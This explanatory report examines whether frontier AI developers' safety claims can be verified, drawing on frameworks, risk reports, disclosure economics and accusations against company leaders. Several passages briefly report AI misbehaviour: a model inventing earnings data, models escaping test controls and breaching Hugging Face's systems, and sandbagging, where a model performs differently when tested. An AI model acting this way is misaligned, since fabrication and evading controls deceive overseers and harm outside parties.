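# Can the safety claims of frontier AI companies be trusted? Accusations of concealment, broken commitments and outside verification

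## What AI companies claim about safety, and why outsiders cannot easily check it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts grades company practice, covers those three along with Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. These companies are the main source of information about how dangerous their systems are, because they run most of the tests, keep the logs and decide what to publish.

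A safety claim is a developer's statement about how risky a model is, how the company tested it or what protects the public from it. It can be a document of nearly two hundred pages or a sentence in an interview. Many people use these claims to make decisions. Users decide whether to give a model their private files, and employees decide whether to stay or raise an alarm. Investors estimate the chance of a lawsuit or a halted release. Legislators consider whether new rules are necessary, and regulators decide where to look first.

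Developers rely on each other's claims too. OpenAI allows itself, under certain conditions, to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Some of Anthropic's commitments apply only when it can be confident that rivals are taking similar care, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they are.

### The kinds of claim

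The basic document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Nine of those frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. The three Chinese companies in the index had not published a framework by mid-2026.

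Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the top cybersecurity threshold, Critical, if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems with no human involved. Such a model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It then announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

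OpenAI's staff write this policy, run the evaluations and judge the results. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members, makes the final decision and can decide without it. The board may reverse a decision. Readers have to trust that the company has classified each model correctly, and it can be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of changes to its framework that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed one threshold, on the automation of AI research. Ruling this out for Claude Opus 4.6 took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

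Companies publish a system card, which some call a model card, with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release, including what it tested, what it found in each risk category and why it decided to deploy. It may redact or summarise these findings. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it judges that a release warrants outside testing and that such testing is feasible.

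Readers of a system card mostly cannot see how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability. A model's score depends on this work, called elicitation, which can include having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of many attempts. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework, in October 2024, it reported that some of its evaluations had lacked these techniques. An internal report had recorded the gap. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had seriously underestimated the model's ability, and that may well be right, but nobody could have worked it out from the score alone.

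In a risk report, a newer kind of document, a developer makes its case every few months for how large the risks from all its models are, including unreleased ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the company's current framework, and it rated the risk of sabotage by the company's own models "very low but not negligible". Under the July version of that framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft the report. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, then pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body in Anthropic's governance. At least 200 employees get the full text.

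The company removes some passages from the public version for security, commercial or other reasons. The February report is missing a whole appendix, including its title. Anthropic promises to mark every cut and to try to justify it briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level". It must arrange an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, but that review may stay private. Without such a request, Anthropic must arrange one only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the cuts are so heavy that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own leadership and oversight bodies decide whether that is so.

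An outside reviewer who is given access sees much more than the public does. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had access to five passages that were not in the public text, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Even a full risk report falls short of the standard in aviation or nuclear power. Those industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says it is building towards safety cases, but doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

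Voluntary commitments, public promises that no law enforces, usually come with less evidence than any of these documents, and a chief executive's remarks often come with none. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that each of these calls depended on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time and on verifiable terms. None specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge, so it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether a company had broken its promise.

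The institute also concluded that reassuring messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so its conclusions warrant some caution, though it left the grading to its panel.

### From promises to partial law

The first big set of promises dates from July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included testing by outsiders, public reporting on capabilities and safety, and protection of model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identified the flaw in the design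 as the lack of any mechanism to monitor what the companies then did. Their compliance varied widely, judging by the public evidence.

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, following an idea METR had put forward the same year. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to adopt such frameworks, and four more signed up afterwards, but neither the promises nor the frameworks were legally binding.

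That partly changed in 2025. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, commit to defining measurable tiers of risk. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, but the developers still set the thresholds themselves.

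The companies have kept their own safety policies partly separate from the documents that address their legal duties. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address the Californian and European requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further than the law. Anthropic still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles legal duties in other documents. So someone who finds a promise in a company's safety policy may have to work out which document it belongs to before knowing whether a regulator could enforce it.

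### What stays inside the company

A company's promise, even an enforceable one, is hard to check when the evidence is on the company's own servers. Unreleased models are the clearest example. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic did not plan to release but that its staff were using heavily, with a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions like this one.

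Companies may also use models internally before releasing them, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has already analysed publicly. The 30 days begin only when the company itself makes that determination.

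Alarming claims about an unreleased model are as hard for outsiders to check as reassuring ones. OpenAI made its August announcement about Astra quickly, based on internal evaluations from "the past few days", but the public could not repeat the tests without access to the model.

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehaviour by its models, the earliest from October 2025 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, a model searched public code for leaked access keys, failed to get the figures it needed and made up earnings data. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI models had escaped the controls on a test and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face could notice that breach and complain, but no outsider is in a similar position to notice data invented inside a company's own systems.

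Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the industry has no common framework with explicit standards for disclosure. OpenAI has set its own deadlines, starting at six business days for a case that its staff decide is ready to publish.

### Trust, trustworthiness and the reasons for silence

People's trust in a company may not match how trustworthy it is. They may distrust a careful developer, or trust a careless one that has a good communications team. In a chapter headed "Building trust", OpenAI's framework sets out measures so that the public, governments and other companies "can trust in our adherence to this policy". Some of these measures, such as independent testing, would help outsiders find out whether the company deserves that trust, but others could raise confidence without helping anyone check. Wang and colleagues, who could score only what companies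 had published, warn of the reverse problem, in which a company keeps a commitment but leaves no public trace of it.

A developer deserves trust on safety only if it knows what is wrong with its models and has the candour to report bad findings as readily as good ones. Concealment is a failure of candour in which a developer knowingly hides a risk from people who would act on it, or misstates the risk to them. But a false or missing statement can have other causes, and an incident at Anthropic shows how subtle the difference is.

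The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), citing the company's August risk report, says that the automated filters meant to stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon did not run on some of Anthropic's traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic's February risk report, published during that period, listed the filters among the company's protections and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as very low. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company had not noticed the gap earlier. If so, Anthropic made the February statements without knowing about the error, but the same statements would have been concealment if the people who approved the report had known. Outsiders cannot tell which from the report, because the records of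 who knew about the gap, and when, are internal.

A company can overlook a misconfigured filter, but it can also be misled by its own tests, which is a deeper problem. OpenAI's framework includes a category for sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use. A company whose model did this could publish a false reassurance in good faith.

Some secrecy is also justified. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) gives two reasons for its redactions: some passages would have made misuse easier, and others would have exposed commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to warrant it. Redactions made for the second reason deserve less deference because they protect the company rather than the public. Anthropic gave METR and an internal review team the full text and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate. Wang and colleagues add that a company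 may have good security reasons not to disclose how it guards its model weights, and that it sometimes lacks the authority to release what it has shared with governments or other companies.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) writes that the August report somewhat improved his opinion of Anthropic, because the company disclosed alarming things that it did not have to. He made this conditional on a presumption, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of the public version cannot test that presumption from the text alone. They need verification, which means checking a claim against evidence that the company making it does not control.

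## How an accusation of concealment changes what a safety claim is worth

Someone who cannot check a safety claim can still ask whether the company would have made it even if it were false. If the company would have called its model safe either way, the claim is no evidence of safety, even if it is true. An accusation of concealment gives people a reason to reconsider whether the company would do this, and therefore how much to trust everything else they take on its word.

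### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the listener cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model. A well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. If the two want somewhat different decisions, the sender will not reveal exactly what it knows. In equilibrium, it divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

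Suppose, for example, that a model's risk can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that a regulator wants restrictions exactly as strict as the risk warrants. The developer knows the risk and wants the restrictions to be looser by 0.1. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would understate every figure, so the regulator would stop believing them. The developer can credibly report at most two levels, "low" for risks below 0.7 and "high" for risks above it. The regulator responds to "low" with restrictions of 0.35, the middle of that interval, and to "high" with 0.85. A developer whose model has a risk of exactly 0.7 wants restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so no developer gains by reporting the wrong level. If the gap between what the two sides want grows to 0.25, even these two reports stop being credible, and the regulator does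 best to ignore the developer.

So an interested party can honestly use a reassuring word for a wide range of risks. In this example, "low" includes risks well above the middle of the scale.

A safety claim that outsiders can't verify is worth more when the company's interests are closer to the public's. According to *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when two sides' interests coincide, and talk conveys nothing when their interests are directly opposed. AI developers are somewhere in between, because a disaster would hurt them too but they also want to sell shares. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses are sound while assuring governments that their models do not pose unacceptable risks. A credible accusation of concealment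 suggests that the company's interests are further from the public's than people had thought, which makes its other unverifiable claims less valuable too.

Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets explains how a signal can be more informative than talk. Employers cannot see ability directly, but a degree can reveal it, even if the studies taught nothing useful, as long as able people find a degree easier to get. Opening a developer's logs to an outside evaluator works in a similar way, because a developer with a hidden problem has much more to lose from it than a developer without one. Sponsoring a lavish safety conference is expensive but gives outsiders no such evidence, because it costs the same whether or not the developer is hiding something.

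### What silence tells an outsider

Companies can also leave a result out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. The paper treats these as two ends of a continuum. A statement for which an executive could be sued or prosecuted would fall somewhere between them.

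Grossman and Milgrom argued that readers should be able to infer a bad result from a company's silence. Suppose five developers have run the same test, and their verified scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the best. If nobody publishes, readers can only assume that each developer scored the average, 3. The developer with a 5 therefore publishes. The average among the other four is 2.5, so the developer with a 4 publishes too, and the developers with a 3 and a 2 follow for the same reason. Only the developer with a 1 stays silent, and readers can then work out its score.

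This argument fails if a developer may have nothing to report, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose readers think there is only a 50% chance that a developer ran the test. Developers with a 1 or a 2 can now hide among those that never ran it, and a reader's best estimate for a silent developer is about 2.6, which is higher than either score. If a credible accuser then convinces readers there is a 90% chance that the developer ran the test, the estimate falls to about 1.7, even though nobody has seen the score.

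Developers can often conceal safety test results in this way. OpenAI, for instance, decides case by case whether to bring in outside testers, so a missing outside result may mean only that no test took place. If a rule named the tests every developer must run, a missing result would be much stronger evidence that the developer was hiding something.

The argument also fails if disclosure harms the company. In the earlier example where all five developers ran the test, publishing might give away trade secrets worth one point. The developer with a 2 would then end up with 1 if it published and 1.5 if it stayed silent along with the developer below it, so it would stay silent. If the loss is large enough, companies will also withhold good results.

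Even without these complications, people may not be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument with a simple laboratory game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to act, and on average they were right. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out, unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what was missing.

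### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much an accusation can matter. Suppose one in five models has a serious problem, and each developer knows whether its own model does. A candid developer reports the problem, while a concealing developer says "safe" regardless. Readers can't tell which kind they are dealing with, but they assign a probability *c* to the developer being candid.

Take 1,000 models, of which 200 have a serious problem, and let *c* be 0.9. Candid developers report 180 of the problems and concealing developers hide 20. The 800 sound models also get the label "safe", so 20 of the 820 models with that label have a problem, or 2.4%. In general:

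P(problem, given "safe") = 0.2(1 − *c*) / (0.8 + 0.2(1 − *c*))

Now add an audit that catches 80% of hidden problems and never raises a false alarm.

| Probability of candour (*c*) | Risk after "safe" | Risk after "safe" and a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.75 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| 0 | 20% | 4.8% |

In the bottom row, where the developer is certain to conceal, the word "safe" leaves the risk at 20%, exactly where it started.

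Suppose somebody accuses a developer of concealment, and such an accusation is three times as likely against a concealing developer as against a candid one. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, readers divide the odds of candour by three. Odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so *c* falls from 0.9 to 0.75 and the risk rises from 2.4% to 5.9%. The risk more than doubles, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. The proportional increase is smaller for a developer that readers already doubted. If *c* starts at 0.5, the same accusation raises the risk from 11.1% to 15.8%.

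The audit can more than make up for this. At *c* = 0.5, it brings the risk back down to 2.4%, the same as after an unaudited claim from a developer with a *c* of 0.9. Even if the developer is certain to conceal, the risk after a clean audit is only 4.8%, less than the 5.9% that remains after an unaudited claim from a developer that is probably candid.

In this simple world only a candid developer admits to a problem, so a single admission would prove the developer candid. Zvi reasoned much the same way about Anthropic's August report, but a real developer can report a moderate problem and use the trust it gains to hide a severe one.

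The example also assumes that developers know about their own problems. If their tests find only 70% of them, the risk is 7.0% even when the developer is perfectly candid. At *c* = 0.9 the risk is 8.5%, and the accusation raises it to 10.6%. Full candor would reduce the 8.5% only to 7.0%, while perfect tests would reduce it to 2.4%.

The factor of three is also an assumption, and it depends on the accuser. An accusation from a rival or litigant who would have made it anyway is almost no evidence, while one from an employee with documents may be strong evidence. Three independent accusations, each with a factor of three, would lower *c* from 0.9 to 0.25, but three people repeating one source should count as one accusation. If the accusation is about a particular model, readers should also revise their starting estimate of 20%. They may need to revise it even if the accusation is more general,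 because developers that conceal problems may also tend to be careless about preventing them.

The audit's 80% catch rate is the least reliable number, because it assumes that a problem hidden from the public is less well hidden from the auditor. A developer that chooses what the auditor sees can lower the catch rate for the problems it wants to hide. At a catch rate of 30%, the risk at *c* = 0.5 is 8.0% instead of 2.4%. But a developer that expects an auditor to find a problem may report it first, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

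### How people lose and regain trust

Real audiences do not use Bayes' rule. Slovic, in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. As part of his evidence, 103 college students rated how strongly 45 imaginary news events would affect their trust in the managers of a nuclear power plant. Bad news affected trust much more than good news did. The good news that raised trust most was that a local board had gained the authority to close the plant.

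Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. A developer that conceals problems would still call a safe model safe, just as a candid one would, so even a long run of accurate safety claims is much weaker evidence about candour than one exposed lie. Prior trust also matters. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's reactions to news depended on their initial trust in the industry as well as on whether the news was good or bad.

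Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, studied what the accused can do about an accusation. Students played a manager hiring a tax accountant and watched a filmed interview in which a recruiter raised an allegation, without proof, that the applicant had understated a client's capital gains in her last job. Depending on the version, the allegation was either that she had not known the tax rules well enough (a failure of competence) or that she had done it on purpose (a failure of integrity).

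In a pilot study, 71 students rated a job applicant on a seven-point scale. An allegation of deliberate misreporting was enough to cut her average integrity rating from 5.11 to 2.14 and the students' willingness to hire her from 4.84 to 2.00.

In the first main experiment, 200 students rated the applicant after she either apologised or denied responsibility. After the competence allegation, they rated her integrity at 5.32 if she apologised and 4.27 if she denied responsibility. After the integrity allegation, the denial earned the higher rating, 4.39 compared with 2.73 for an apology. Yet the denial was not evidence of innocence, since a guilty applicant could have said the same words.

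In the second experiment, 444 students also learned the result of an official investigation. When it found the applicant guilty of deliberate misreporting, her integrity rating was 2.72 if she had falsely denied it and 2.63 if she had apologised. Kim and colleagues concluded that the penalty for the lie might be too small to deter it. The students were, however, less willing to hire her after the false denial (2.82) than after the apology (4.07). Denial lowered the integrity rating much more when the investigation found a competence failure. That applicant was rated 4.60 if she had apologised but 2.62 if she had denied it, about the same as an applicant who had cheated on purpose.

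These results suggest that companies have an incentive to deny accusations of concealment and to present anything they do admit as a mistake. Anthropic may well have overlooked the gap in its bioweapon filters, but a company that knew about such a gap would also have good reason to call it an oversight.

In the experiments, neither apology nor denial fully restored trust in the applicant. The participants were students judging a stranger from a short video, so the exact numbers probably do not carry over to companies with long public records. *Denial outperforms apology* (Fuoli et al.) notes that crisis communication researchers have generally regarded apology as the best way to restore a company's image, in contrast to the experiments on individuals accused of dishonesty.

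### Secrecy with a good reason

Sometimes a company knowingly withholds information about a danger and is right to do so. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery.

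An outsider has some reason to believe them, because other people had seen the findings. Three days earlier, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US agencies had confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, and had said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". A company that wanted to conceal a finding is unlikely to have taken it to the government.

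But the government's messages were hard to interpret. On the same day, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US communications and breaks foreign codes, called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption (*US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, The Korea Herald, 2026). A threat can be significant without being immediate, so the two descriptions are compatible, but many people did not take them that way. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to move quickly to new algorithms.

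*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, by the security researcher Soghoian (2026), criticises the secrecy. Cryptographers had to guess which algorithms were affected, in one case from the algorithms that the NSA had flagged in its guidance. As he understands it, those who knew were sworn to secrecy. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, and notes that many cryptographers distrust the agency. So the best-informed outside party had its own reasons for secrecy, which makes its confirmation less valuable than a disinterested expert's.

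Omitting the methods is easy to defend, because publishing them would help attackers. The case for withholding the names of the algorithms is less clear, since the names would help attackers choose targets but would also help defenders decide what to replace first. Leaving out the dates is harder to justify. They might help a rival judge how fast the unreleased models are improving, but outsiders need them to check whether the companies told the government promptly.

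A company's record in similar cases is useful too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) disclosed two attacks that affected no system in production. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, anyone could easily check the HAWK attack by running the code, while the AES result was harder to verify. Anthropic therefore published when publication was fairly harmless and held back when it was dangerous, as one would expect if security were its real reason for holding back.

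The companies are also moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, though they had planned to take several years. This expensive step is good evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously, but it does not support the claim that the public faces no immediate threat.

None of this shows much about how candid either company would be about its own failures. The weaknesses are in old mathematics that neither company invented, and finding them made the companies' models look impressive. Admitting that a safeguard had failed, or that a model had deceived its testers, would hurt a company more and so would be better evidence of candour.

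Each company could make the secrecy easier to check later by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its dated internal report now and releasing the report once the vulnerable systems are gone. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the report's contents. After the release, anyone could confirm that the report matched the fingerprint and compare its dates with the government's records. The joint statement includes no such arrangement and no date for fuller disclosure.

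## The accusations against company leaders, and their replies

Critics accuse the leaders of AI companies of hiding facts, misstating them, and openly taking risks. Press accounts often merge these charges, but they affect a company's credibility differently. Knowingly hiding or misstating a risk is concealment, and it makes everything else the company says less credible. A leader who takes a risk openly may be reckless, but readers can still believe what the company publishes about it.

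### The removal of Sam Altman

The best-documented charge of concealment came from the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board gave no examples. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and three of the four directors who had voted against him had left the board.

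One of the three, Helen Toner, gave a fuller account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said Altman had given the board inaccurate information several times about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. She also said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives an example. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. The committee's records could show whether Altman's statement was false, but not whether he knew it was.

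The same article describes two omissions. Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not mention this to the board. The directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. Omissions are harder to judge than false statements. The India test, for example, counts as concealment only if Altman knew about it and understood that the directors would want to know.

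Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor, who had become the board's chair, responded by citing a review that the new board had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that his conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development had not caused the decision.

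That last finding is compatible with Toner's account, although OpenAI's defenders often cite it against her. A director can distrust what a chief executive tells her about safety reviews without thinking that any product on sale is dangerous. The summary did not cover whether Altman's statements about the safety reviews were true, which is what matters for his candour. OpenAI also kept the underlying findings private, so outsiders have to take the review's conclusions on trust.

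The old board had relied partly on Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors. In May 2026 he testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had set out the evidence in a 52-page document at the board's request. The document described a "consistent pattern of lying" and accused Altman of undermining executives and pitting them against one another.

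In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that much of this material had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Some of the accusers were therefore relying on the same source, which makes the case weaker than it would be if the same number of people had made their accusations independently.

Sutskever soon said he regretted his part in the removal and supported Altman's return. He later testified that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed, CBS News reported, so his reversal did not retract the charges. By the time he testified, his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he had a lot to lose by damaging the company, although he also runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence.

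### What witnesses told the court in 2026

Sutskever was testifying in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded its competitor xAI. Musk accused OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman, Altman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed and about $150 billion in damages paid to the nonprofit.

Musk's lawyers had an interest in making Altman look dishonest. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it and have that control pass to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). But much of the testimony about Altman's honesty came from people who had worked with him. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy, DW reported.

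Murati's testimony was the most specific about safety. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, which reviews models before release (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No". According to AI Directory, she had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the board reviewed the model.

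Molo made a more damaging accusation, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others it did not need one, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. Murati also seems to have been talking about GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, which cites the New Yorker. If so, her testimony supports Molo's claim about the false statement but contradicts his claim that no review took place. She also called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", so she was not accusing OpenAI of releasing a dangerous product.

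Toner, a former director who had voted to remove Altman, testified that the board acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than on any single cause. Tasha McCauley, another former director who had voted for the removal, said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and had heard that other people in the company were copying his dishonesty.

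One of McCauley's examples concerned the board. After Toner published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's safety policy, Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed from the board, according to the account of McCauley's testimony in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. If this is true, Altman was using false information to influence who oversaw him, although the example has little to do with any model.

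Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the company's priorities. In late 2024 she learned that it was dissolving her team, which prepared for the risks of AI as capable as humans. She also said that it was disbanding the team that worked on keeping such AI under human control. She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that work. Her testimony doesn't show deception, because a company can neglect safety research without deceiving anyone.

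An expert witness, the former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, said a nonprofit board should not tolerate a release without a safety review or a chief executive who failed to give it complete information. He was assuming that Molo would prove his version of events, so his opinion is not evidence that the events happened. Schizer estimated that Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000.

Altman told the jury that he was an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" and had not been trying to deceive the board, according to MEXC's *Altman denies deception as Musk trial puts OpenAI’s future on the line* (2026). Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he typically did but had told the occasional lie, the Daily Journal reported. His denial of any intent to deceive did not rule out that he had given the board false information by mistake.

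On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so it never considered the underlying allegations, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was unanimous but advisory. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case, saying substantial evidence supported the finding (WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk vowed to appeal.

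Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled much about safety. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, the jurors would have considered whether OpenAI's founders had misappropriated Musk's donations and broken promises to him. No court has found that Altman lied about safety, and the dismissal did not clear him of that accusation.

The remaining evidence comes from Toner and Murati, who say that Altman made particular false statements about safety reviews to directors and colleagues. The statements they describe were not in anything OpenAI published, but they still matter to outsiders because OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decisions on safeguards, and a misinformed board may not realise that it should.

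### What Jacob Coxon did and did not allege

Until 2026, most researchers who resigned with public warnings criticised OpenAI. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned. In a letter he reproduced in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The American Bazaar took this to mean that Anthropic's practice differed from its public statements on safety. That is one reading, but Sharma said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society at large. He also wrote that much about the company had inspired him.

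A post quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum page *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses Anthropic's leaders more directly. Its author says they have been "misleading and deceptive", have held contradictory positions and have lobbied to weaken regulation. The alleged dishonesty concerns policy and promises rather than the results of safety tests.

Jacob Coxon's resignation got far more attention. On 8 September 2026 Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on the early stages of training models, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that more than 100 million people had seen his posts within a couple of days. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

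He wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). By his account, Anthropic's staff reasoned that no competitor would be as responsible.

None of this is an accusation of concealment. Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under but, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone. In an interview the next day, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut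 corners" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*).

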